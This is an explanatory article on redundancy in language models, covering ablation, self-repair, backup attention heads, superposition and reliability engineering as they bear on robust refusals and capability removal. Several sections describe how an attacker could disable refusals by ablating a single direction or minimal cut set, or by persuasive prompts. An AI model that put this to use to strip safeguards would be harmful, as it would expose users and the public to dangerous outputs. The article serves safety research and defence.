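# Redundancy in neural networks: how it protects safe behaviour and hinders the removal of capabilities

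## What does it mean for a neural network to be redundant?

A neural network is redundant for a behaviour when more than one part of it can produce that behaviour. Engineers add redundancy on purpose, for example by giving an aircraft a second hydraulic system in case the first one fails. In a language model, redundancy usually arises without anyone designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model predicts text well, and researchers find out afterwards which parts can substitute for others. Redundancy can protect safe behaviour, because a model whose habit of refusing dangerous requests rests on several separate parts will keep that habit if one of them is damaged. It can also make dangerous knowledge harder to remove. If several parts store what a model knows about growing a pathogen, an attempt to delete that knowledge may affect one and miss the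 others.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process these vectors in a series of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack of layers as a series of additions to a running total, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the stream equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers added. The vector contains a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

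Each layer consists of attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, when the model has to complete a sentence with a name, a head can fetch that name from ten words back. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributes. A neuron computes one number from the vector at its own position and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the stream.

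Another kind of part, a direction, can't be found by looking at the wiring. A stream of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a model often represents a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful, by how far the point lies along a particular direction in that space. Many heads and neurons can push the point along the same direction. "Component" means any part whose output a researcher can measure and change separately, whether it is a head, a neuron, a whole layer or a direction.

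At the end the model multiplies the final vector by a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, its logit. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies the odds that the model picks it by about 2.7. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. If the components write the vectors C₁, C₂, … Cₙ into the stream and w is the row for the right token, then its logit is

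w·C₁ + w·C₂ + … + w·Cₙ,

apart from a rescaling step just before the multiplication. This structure leaves plenty of room for redundancy. What one component writes stays in the stream unless a later one cancels it, and nothing prevents two components from writing the same thing.

### Ablation, direct effect and total effect

Researchers find out what a component does by ablating it, which means running the model with that component's output replaced by something else and seeing what changes. Three kinds of replacement are common.

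- Zero ablation puts in zeros. It is the simplest method, but few components output anything close to zero in normal running, so the later layers receive an input unlike those they met in training.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over many texts, which keeps whatever is typical and deletes whatever was specific to this text.
- Resample ablation puts in the output that the component gave on some other, unrelated text. The value is realistic but noisy, and for that reason McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew their replacements from 15 alternative prompts.

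The choice of ablation method matters. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied one attention head in a small model, Pythia-160M, and found that zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been raising it.

When a component is ablated, later components can change their outputs in response. The direct effect of the ablation is the change in the model's output when every other component keeps the value it had before. The total effect is the change when all later components recompute their outputs. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, removing it has a direct effect of −0.5. But when the researcher runs the altered model to the end, the logit might fall by only 0.2. Rushing and Nanda count the difference, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, as self-repair, because later parts of the network have made up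 0.3 of the lost 0.5. In real models, self-repair is widespread, but it is partial and erratic.

A small total effect does not prove, however, that the network has a spare, meaning a second way of producing the same signal. McGrath and colleagues show this with a toy model. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is an early component that normally takes the value u, and f is a later component that can react to x. The ablation sets x to zero. In the first case, f is 0 when x equals u and switches to u otherwise, so y is u both before and after the ablation because f takes over. In the second case, f always equals −x, cancelling x, so y is 0 both before and after. The ablation has a direct effect of −u and a total effect of zero in both cases, but only the first contains a spare, because in the second the output never carried a signal to preserve.

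### Four things that go by the name of redundancy

The simplest form of redundancy is a set of identical copies. Two neurons with the same inputs and outputs do the same job on every text, so the network can lose either one, provided that what remains is strong enough. However, any text that makes one copy fail will also make the other fail.

A backup, by contrast, does little until another component fails. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. When the text runs "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", and three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing that name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the right name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and that ablating all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight other heads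 compensate. Ablating the three and the eight together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of ablating each alone. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like a useless component on any measurement that takes components one at a time in the intact model, including its activity and the effect of ablating it. The two can then be told apart only after the primary heads are removed.

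Biologists tend to keep the word redundancy for identical parts and use degeneracy when parts of different structure do the same job. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001) that degeneracy appears at every level of life, from genes to whole populations. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* gives the classic example of the genetic code, in which several different three-letter codons specify the same amino acid, so some mutations leave the protein unchanged. It also describes Eve Marder's work on a small circuit of nerve cells that generates a rhythm, where two simulated circuits with quite different ion channels and synapses fire in the same pattern. Marder's example shows that two separate circuits can reach the same result by different means, but a redundant network has to contain both means at once. A language model might do so if it could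 answer "Paris" either by copying the word from earlier in the text or by recalling the capital of France from its parameters.

Copies and degenerate parts differ in how they are built, while a backup is defined by when it acts and can be built either way. For safety purposes, all three provide functional redundancy. A network has functional redundancy for a behaviour when it contains two or more sets of components, called pathways, that can each produce the behaviour with the others disabled. The pathways need not resemble each other or all be active in the intact model.

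The fourth thing is a distributed representation, which spreads information over many components. Spreading information out doesn't necessarily make it hard to destroy, as an example with ten units will show, but people easily assume it does and so mistake distribution for redundancy.

Suppose each of ten units outputs 1 and a later part of the network takes their average. If one unit fails and outputs 0, the average drops to 0.9. If the later part can instead use any unit that still works, each unit serves as a full copy, and nine can fail without affecting the output. Only the part that reads the units differs between these cases, so redundancy is a property of the whole route from storage to output. Now suppose the ten units hold a parity code, in which each outputs 0 or 1, seemingly at random, and the message is whether the number of ones is odd or even. Knowing nine of the values gives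 no information about the message, because the missing one can make the count odd or even. Losing a single unit therefore destroys the message, even though it was spread over as many units as before.

Whether the average counts as redundant depends on how much of the signal the behaviour needs. If a model refuses whenever the average reaches 0.5, any five of the ten units are enough, so the units form two separate groups that can each produce the refusal. If it needs 0.8, the model can lose two units and still refuse, but it has no second group of eight to fall back on, so it tolerates small damage without having functional redundancy.

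Information theory makes these differences exact. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain how to split the information that two sources carry about a target into four amounts: a redundant amount available from either source, an amount unique to each of the two, and a synergistic amount available only from both together. If two units both copy one coin toss, together they carry one bit about it, all of it redundant. If the target is whether two separate coin tosses match, each toss alone carries no information about it, and the two together carry one bit, all of it synergistic. Synergy lets a given number of parts carry more information, but losing one part can destroy the synergistic information. The number of terms grows so fast that a full decomposition becomes intractable at about six sources, and researchers have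 several competing measures of the redundant amount.

A pairwise version still gives some idea of what real models contain. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded the strength of every attention head's output while models from several families wrote 100-token answers, and ranked the heads by how synergistic or redundant their pairings were. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in early and late layers were mostly redundant. The pattern was absent at the start of training and grew as training went on. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads hurt scores on a mathematics benchmark far more than adding noise to random heads, and adding noise to the redundant heads hurt least. This is good evidence that heads that work together cannot necessarily replace each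 other. It is weaker evidence about which heads *can* replace each other, because the measure uses only the strength of each output, and two heads' outputs may strengthen and weaken together while their content is entirely different.

### Superposition

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "distributed", composition and superposition. Suppose neurons must encode sixteen objects, made up of four shapes in four colours. A code with one neuron per object needs sixteen neurons, and if one fails, the model can no longer represent one object, such as the red circle. A compositional code needs eight neurons, one for each colour and each shape. If the "red" neuron fails, the model can no longer recognise red, but it can still tell circles from squares. The densest code uses four neurons as four binary digits. If one fails, the sixteen objects collapse into eight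 pairs, and later layers cannot distinguish the two objects in each pair. None of these codes has a spare neuron, and a single failure affects the most objects in the code that shares its neurons most heavily.

Superposition is the general form of that sharing. A network in superposition represents more features, meaning properties of its input, than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features often occurred together, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, the network represented extra ones by letting their directions overlap. Overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint trace of others, but rare features seldom occur together, and a simple nonlinear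 step can filter out much of the noise. Large models are under strong pressure to do the same. Elhage and colleagues estimate that the neurons in the layers before the midpoint of a 50-layer transformer outnumber the dimensions of its residual stream by about a hundred to one.

Removing one feature cleanly is hard when features have overlapping directions. If five features are spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane, like the spokes of a wheel, deleting one feature's direction collapses the plane to a line. On each side of the deleted feature, the nearest feature keeps 95 per cent of its length and the next keeps 59 per cent. These two now point the same way, so later layers can tell them apart only by strength. With thousands of dimensions, each overlap is much smaller, but there are far more features to overlap with, and a deletion may slightly weaken many of them. A deletion can also remove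 too little. If the researcher's estimate of the direction is off by 10 degrees, about 17 per cent of the feature's length survives.

Superposition differs from redundancy because in superposition many features share one component, whereas redundancy gives one behaviour several pathways. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* calls the biological counterpart of superposition multifunctionality, in which a single component has several functions. A network can have both superposition and redundancy, and then anyone trying to remove an ability has to find every pathway for it and disable each one without harming other functions that use the same components.

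### Capability and disposition

A network is redundant only for a particular behaviour, and it matters whether that behaviour is a capability (something the model can do) or a disposition (something it tends to do). *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, calling dispositions "propensities", and scores the two differently. In the usual model of ability, more ability only improves the chance of success. A propensity such as risk aversion has a range that suits the task, and a model can fail by falling above or below it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which may do badly at a persuasion task even though it doesn't lack ability. The European Union's code of practice for AI also has developers examine a model's propensities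 alongside its capabilities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

A model can also have a capability that it doesn't show. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a model as having a capability if its average performance stays clearly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. It distinguishes latent capabilities, which can be brought out by better prompts or by adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs, from absent ones, which require training. Suppressing a capability stops it from showing but leaves it latent, while removing it eliminates what produces it.

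When a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, it may have the relevant chemical knowledge but be disposed to withhold it, or it may lack that knowledge. One way to find out is to disable the refusal and ask again. A correct answer shows that the model has the knowledge, but a wrong answer is less conclusive because a better prompt might still elicit it.

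## Why can redundancy protect one behaviour and block the removal of another?

A behaviour with several pathways survives as long as one of them still works. Redundancy therefore protects safe behaviour when some of its pathways are damaged, but it also makes an unwanted capability harder to remove, because every pathway has to be disabled.

Suppose that refusal has three pathways and that an accident disables each with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The model loses its refusals only if all three fail, which has probability 0.1³, or 0.001. With one pathway, the probability would be a hundred times higher. Now suppose that a dangerous capability has three pathways and that a developer's edit disables each with probability 0.9, again independently. The edit removes the capability with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. With ten pathways, that probability falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about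 0.35, so the capability survives about two times in three even though the edit disables nine pathways on average. To remove all ten with 99 per cent probability, the edit would have to disable each with probability 0.999.

### Pathways and cut sets

The developer is looking for what reliability engineers call a cut set. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) defines this as a combination of basic failures that can cause the outcome the analyst wants to avoid. In a neural network, a cut set for a behaviour is a set of components whose loss disables every pathway that produces the behaviour. The set is minimal if keeping any one of its components working would preserve a pathway. A component that forms a cut set by itself is a single point of failure.

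For example, if one pathway needs both components A and B, and another needs both C and D, disabling the behaviour requires removing one component from each pathway. The smallest cut sets therefore have two members, such as A and C. If the second pathway needs A and C instead, the behaviour still has two pathways, but losing A alone disables both. When each component fails independently with probability 0.1, the two separate pathways both fail with probability 0.036. The two that share A both fail with probability 0.109, which is not much better than the 0.19 for a single pathway. The size of the smallest cut set is therefore a better guide to robustness than the number of pathways.

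Every behaviour has some cut set, since deleting the whole network disables everything. To remove one capability, a developer needs a cut set that the model's other abilities can do without, and superposition makes such sets hard to find. An attacker who wants to disable refusals has a similar constraint, because a model that no longer writes sensible text is useless to them.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

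The mathematics of redundancy goes back to the early days of computing. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, John von Neumann asked how a machine could give dependable answers when its components sometimes make mistakes. His components output 0 or 1, and a faulty one outputs the wrong value. Nothing marks that value as wrong, so the machine cannot simply use whichever copy of a component still works.

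Von Neumann's first solution was to run three copies and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. For η = 0.1 this comes to 0.028, compared with 0.001 for a system that needs only one working copy. The voter can fail too. If it reverses the result with probability ε, the error rate after the vote is

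ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When a long computation repeats this step many times, errors build up until the output is no better than a coin toss if ε is one sixth or more. If ε is below one sixth, the error rate settles, at just over 10 per cent for voters that fail 8 per cent of the time. It can never fall below ε, because nothing corrects the last voter's mistakes.

Von Neumann's second solution gets round that limit by replacing every wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its wires are on and as "no" if at most 7 per cent are. With components that fail one time in 200, an operation goes wrong about 3 per cent of the time on bundles of 1,000 wires, and about three times in ten billion on bundles of 10,000. An improvement this large requires errors on different wires to stay independent. The design therefore shuffles the wires between stages, so that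 wires with a common source do not all feed the same voter. Von Neumann admitted that his assumption of a constant error rate, unaffected by the inputs or by earlier errors, was unrealistic.

### When pathways fail together

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several pathways at once. NASA illustrates this with three valves or pumps, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a billion. If 1 per cent of failures come from a cause that all three share, such as a manufacturing defect, all three fail together one time in a hundred thousand, which is ten thousand times as often.

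The usual way to calculate this is to let β be the share of failures that are common to all pathways. For n pathways that each fail with probability p, the chance of losing them all is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

In the refusal example, each pathway has a failure probability p of 0.1, and the number of pathways n is 3. If a tenth of failures are shared, the probability that all three pathways fail is about 0.011 instead of 0.001. Adding seven more pathways reduces it only to 0.010, because extra pathways make it less likely that all of them fail independently but don't reduce the probability of a shared failure. Past a certain point, making the pathways less alike helps more than adding another.

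Common causes of failure help a developer who is trying to remove a capability. If an edit disables each of ten pathways independently with probability 0.9, it removes the capability with probability 0.35. If the pathways always fail together, that probability rises to 0.9. Ideally, a model's refusal pathways would have no common cause of failure, while its dangerous capabilities would share a single weak point.

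Hardware failures may be independent, since two pumps can wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* accepts this for physical wear but points out that it does not automatically hold for mistakes in a program's design. A pathway in a neural network does not wear out. If it fails to recognise a dangerous request, the likely reason is something it did or did not learn in training, which is much closer to a design mistake.

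*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such mistakes are independent. Engineers had proposed having separate teams write versions of the same critical software, then combining the versions' outputs by vote. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment, and was then run on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when their individual failure rates predict only about 127 joint failures if failures are independent. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs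 failed together.

The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which holds in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the possible arrangements. Programs from both universities shared such faults, so a common classroom cannot explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to make the same error. They limit their conclusion to this one application and do not claim that redundant programs are useless.

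Four decades later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment using the same specification, but with AI coding agents in place of students. They accepted 48 programs, written in three programming languages with models from several companies. Programs again failed together too often, on 429 cases instead of the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on 387 of the million cases on average, while a group of three voting by majority failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. Redundancy can therefore be worth having even when the formula for independent failures badly overstates its benefit.

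Programs that look different may still fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) criticises earlier research for measuring how much AI-written programs differ in syntax and meaning but not whether they fail together. Two refusal pathways in a network may also share failures. They may use different heads and different directions, but if both learned from the same examples, they may both miss a dangerous request in a language that those examples left out. A network's pathways also read from one residual stream, and a single round of further training can change all of them. There is little reason to expect them to be more independent than programs that 27 students wrote without consulting each other.

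Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same problem for whole methods of making AI safe. Ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses. This judgement is theoretical, as they did not measure any correlations.

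### Random damage, deliberate attack and the word "guarantee"

The calculations so far treat damage as random, but an adversary looks for the smallest cut set. Suppose a network has 1,000 components and refusal has a single minimal cut set of three. Removing three components at random has a one in 166 million chance of hitting that set, while an adversary who knows which three to remove succeeds every time. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* reports that communication networks in which a few nodes have far more links than the rest keep working through frequent random failures, but break into disconnected pieces when an attacker removes a few of the most important nodes.

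A guarantee against random damage is a statement about probability, such as "refusals survive 999 out of 1,000 edits of this kind". If n trials produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and supporting one in a billion takes about three billion. Measuring each pathway separately and multiplying the failure rates would take fewer trials, but this is valid only if the pathways fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify this assumption for software that has to be that reliable.

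Even an accurate survival rate says little about safety against an adversary, who will choose an edit from the one in a thousand that work. A useful guarantee would state that *no* change to fewer than a given number of components disables the refusal. Proving this would require ruling out every smaller cut set, and the number of candidates grows very quickly with their size. The guarantee would also cover only the kinds of change analysed in its proof. A model that withstands the loss of any two attention heads might still fail when an attacker removes one direction from the residual stream.

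A guarantee is even harder to justify for removal. A developer who guarantees that a capability is gone has to account for every pathway, including undiscovered ones, because an attacker needs only one that survived. A hundred failed attempts to restore the capability are good evidence that those methods don't work, but weaker evidence that other methods won't.

### A redundant capability behind a fragile refusal

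A model gives a harmful answer only if it has a working capability and its refusal fails. If the two events are independent, the probability of harm is the product of their probabilities. The table combines the earlier numbers, assuming that the developer has already tried to remove the capability with an edit that disables each pathway with probability 0.9.

| | Refusal has one pathway (fails with probability 0.1) | Refusal has three, with a tenth of failures shared (0.011) | An attacker has disabled refusal (1) |
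|---|---|---|---|
| Capability had one pathway (survives with probability 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Capability had ten pathways (survives with probability 0.65) | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.65 |

The lower right-hand cell describes a model with a redundant capability behind a refusal that has a single point of failure. Its developer may see few harmful answers in ordinary use, because accidents rarely disable the refusal. But once an attacker finds the weak point, the capability is available about two times in three.

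Multiplying the probabilities can also understate the risk, because one event may affect both refusal and capability. For instance, training on harmful examples could both weaken refusals and restore the harmful knowledge. If refusal fails a tenth of the time and the capability works whenever refusal fails, the 0.065 in the table rises to 0.1.

### Fail-open and fail-closed design

Engineers also decide what a system should do when part of it breaks. A system that fails open lets things through, like an electric lock on a fire exit that releases when the power goes off, while one that fails closed blocks them, like a vault that stays shut. Knight and Leveson mention the Gothenburg railway in Sweden, where two separately written programs controlled the signals. If their results differed, the signals turned red. A fault in one program alone could therefore stop the trains but not make them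 collide.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply these terms to refusals. They call current models fail-open because suppressing a single direction is enough to make a model comply with harmful requests, even though several directions take part in refusing. Their remedy is to train models to refuse through several independent pathways. In the stricter engineering sense, such a model would still fail open, since it would comply once an attacker had disabled every pathway. A model that failed closed in that sense would answer only while some internal signal marked the request as safe. Destroying the signal would make the model refuse, so an attacker would have to forge it instead.

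If any one of three pathways can trigger a refusal, and each wrongly reacts to 1 per cent of harmless requests, the model may refuse up to 3 per cent of them. Requiring two of the three to agree would reduce false refusals, but an attacker would then have to disable only two pathways instead of all three.

### Where the model is too simple

Cut sets treat a pathway as either working or broken. NASA acknowledges this limitation in its own method, where a valve that opens halfway is difficult to represent. In a language model, effects usually vary in degree, and a prompt can change how many pathways the model needs. Suppose three pathways each add 2 to the score for refusing, and the model refuses when their total exceeds the score for complying. If the score for complying is 1, an attacker has to disable all three pathways. If a persuasive prompt raises that score to 5, disabling any one is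 enough. The prompt removes the redundancy without damaging any pathway, so a model that looks robust on blunt requests may have no redundancy left on persuasive ones.

Partial removal has a similar problem, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If an edit reduces a model's success rate at a dangerous task from 80 per cent to 5 per cent, an attacker who can check the answers and make 60 independent attempts still has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

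The model also assumes that the remaining components keep doing what they did before the damage, but self-repair violates this assumption. In GPT-2 small, the three heads that write the correct name look like a cut set, but ablating them causes their backups to take over. A list of pathways based on the intact network can therefore omit the ones that matter most after an edit.

Finally, a cut set describes a network with fixed parameters, but further training can build new pathways after the developer's edit. Suppose an edit removes all three pathways of a capability with probability 0.73, and later training restores one of them half the time. The chance that the capability is still gone falls to about 0.36. Training can also rebuild refusals, and Coalson and Hong use this by disabling the refusal directions they have found and training the model until it refuses without them.

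## What happens when part of a language model is removed?

When researchers ablate one part of a language model, the output often changes by less than that part was contributing, because later parts compensate for its removal. This effect is well documented in small models predicting a single word, but it is less clear how much it protects larger models, or abilities that take many words to show.

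### The name movers and their backups

The first detailed case came from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to find every attention head that helps the model complete sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John at the store, in which John hands a drink to someone and the model has to supply "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification. A model can solve it by listing the names, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. They measured performance by the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3 per cent of the time.

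The heads they found follow roughly that procedure. Some detect that "John" has appeared before. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes three "name mover" heads attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. Two other heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, which counteracts the name movers.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about unrelated people. They expected the model to fail at the task, but the margin fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads were now writing the right name, and the researchers called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers, two had attended to both names equally, one had favoured the wrong name, and one had seemed to track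 the subjects of clauses.

Gong and colleagues also measured how much the backups compensate. On their prompts, the same ablation of the name movers lowers the margin from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups together add 0.57 to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the ablation. To test whether this increase matters, they ablated the name movers again but held the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell 0.57 further than it had when the backups could respond.

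The right name still leads by about 1.7 logits when the backups are held fixed, so these eight heads cannot be the model's only other support. Wang and colleagues had found a similar gap in their own account. Their full list of 26 heads, backups included, reproduces 87 per cent of the margin when they ablate every other head. If the list were complete, the 26 heads and the whole model should also respond alike when both lose the same heads. They did when the researchers chose the heads at random, but when the researchers searched for the choices that would expose the largest difference, the two margins differed by as much as 3.09. So nobody had a full list of the pathways, even for one narrow task in a model with 144 attention heads.

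### Ablating one layer at a time

McGrath and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for the same behaviour in a larger model and a different task. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from the lab's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". They ablated either all the attention heads or all the neurons (the MLP) in one layer, and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

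Ablation removes what a layer writes to the output and also deprives later layers of their usual input. One would therefore expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. In most layers it was smaller. To find out where the missing damage had gone, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect (DE) of every later layer before and after the ablation. They defined the compensatory effect of ablating an attention layer as the sum of the changes:

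compensatory effect = Σ (DE after − DE before) over later attention layers + Σ (DE after − DE before) over later MLPs.

The MLP in the ablated layer counts as later because it runs after the attention heads. Suppose the ablated layer added 2 to the logit before it was ablated. If a later attention layer now adds 1.3 instead of 0.5, and a later MLP subtracts 0.4 instead of 1, the compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, or 70 per cent of the loss.

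Both kinds of change in this example occur in the real model. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. The second change happens in late MLPs, which normally push down the logit of the leading token, a behaviour the researchers call "erasure". These MLPs push the logit down less when earlier attention layers have raised it less.

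In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92 per cent of the variance in how later layers changed. This figure measures how predictable the response was from one prompt to the next, not how much of the loss was restored. If later layers always restored exactly a third of the loss, the variance explained would be 100 per cent. At every layer past the 13th, the response was on average smaller than the loss.

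Layer 23 is also a poor example of one part taking over from another, because almost all of the response there came from reduced erasure. A late MLP that subtracts less preserves more of the surviving signal but does not supply a second source of it. Compensation by other attention heads looks more like a backup, and it contributed more to the response when McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers.

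DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the backups.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Sentences about Mary and facts about baseball players are a tiny part of the text a model processes, and a whole layer is a large part of a model to remove. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens from the Pythia models' training data. They repeated the measurement in several model families, including GPT-2 and Llama. They measured self-repair as the total effect on the logit of the correct next token minus the direct effect. Most heads matter on few tokens, so for each head they focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

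Self-repair appeared in every model family, mostly for heads in later layers. On average it was partial, but it varied widely between tokens. For the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M often had a substantial direct effect, but the size of that effect barely predicted the damage from ablating the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to follow simple rules or have a single explanation.

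They also found self-repair where there seemed to be nothing left to do the repairing. In Pythia models the heads and neurons of a layer run in parallel, so no component acts after a head in the last layer. Only the final rescaling step remains. This step, called LayerNorm, divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor falls to some smaller number S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer,

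Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the total effect of the ablation on the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the direct effect. Suppose that logit is 15, the head had been adding 0.5 to it, so that ΔDE is −0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The head took away 0.5 and the logit fell by only 0.21, although the divisor had shrunk by just 2 per cent and no component had changed its output. Small constant terms aside, the rescaling multiplies every token's logit by the same factor. It therefore cannot put the right token back in first place once an ablation has cost it that position.

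Rushing and Nanda estimate LayerNorm's contribution to self-repair at about 30 per cent, but they are inconsistent about what this is a percentage of. Their calculation gives 30 per cent of the head's direct effect, whereas in their discussion they put it at up to about 30 per cent of the self-repair. If later parts restore 60 per cent of a direct effect, for example, then 30 per cent of the direct effect is half of the repair. The calculation also sets each token's share to zero if it is negative and to 100 per cent if it is higher than that, because the raw ratios are too extreme to average. Rushing and Nanda offer the number as a sign that the mechanism exists, and it is too rough to support more than that.

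LayerNorm had a smaller role in other experiments. When Gong and colleagues kept LayerNorm's divisor fixed in GPT-2 small, the backup name movers retained about 80 per cent of their growth in importance. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged statements true or false. The researchers attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the response they checked to renormalisation.

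Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron reacts by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the 0.7 difference counts as self-repair. A few such neurons can account for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active neuron compensated for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. But different neurons do the repair on different text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

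All of these studies measure the score of one next token, mostly in models that are small or old by current standards. The score can recover for at least three reasons: another component does the same job, a neuron erases less, or the divisor is smaller. Only the first is evidence of functional redundancy, and the other component may supply the word only in the kind of sentence tested.

### Larger models repair less of the same damage

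In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the Mary-and-John task to test whether self-repair changes with model size. They compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. The heads that retrieve the name differ in strength between models, so removing the same number from each would make the comparison unfair. Instead, they removed heads from each model until about 0.8 logits of direct contribution was gone, then measured how far the margin fell on 2,000 new sentences. In a second run, they held the main backup heads at their original outputs.

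| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall in margin with main backups held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

A negative number means the margin rose. The three smaller models recovered slightly more than the whole loss, while the three larger ones recovered between a third and a half of it. When Gupta and colleagues instead removed ten heads from each model, the smallest model recovered about 80 per cent of the loss and the largest recovered 29 per cent. However, the amount removed in that test varied from 1.3 to 3.7 logits.

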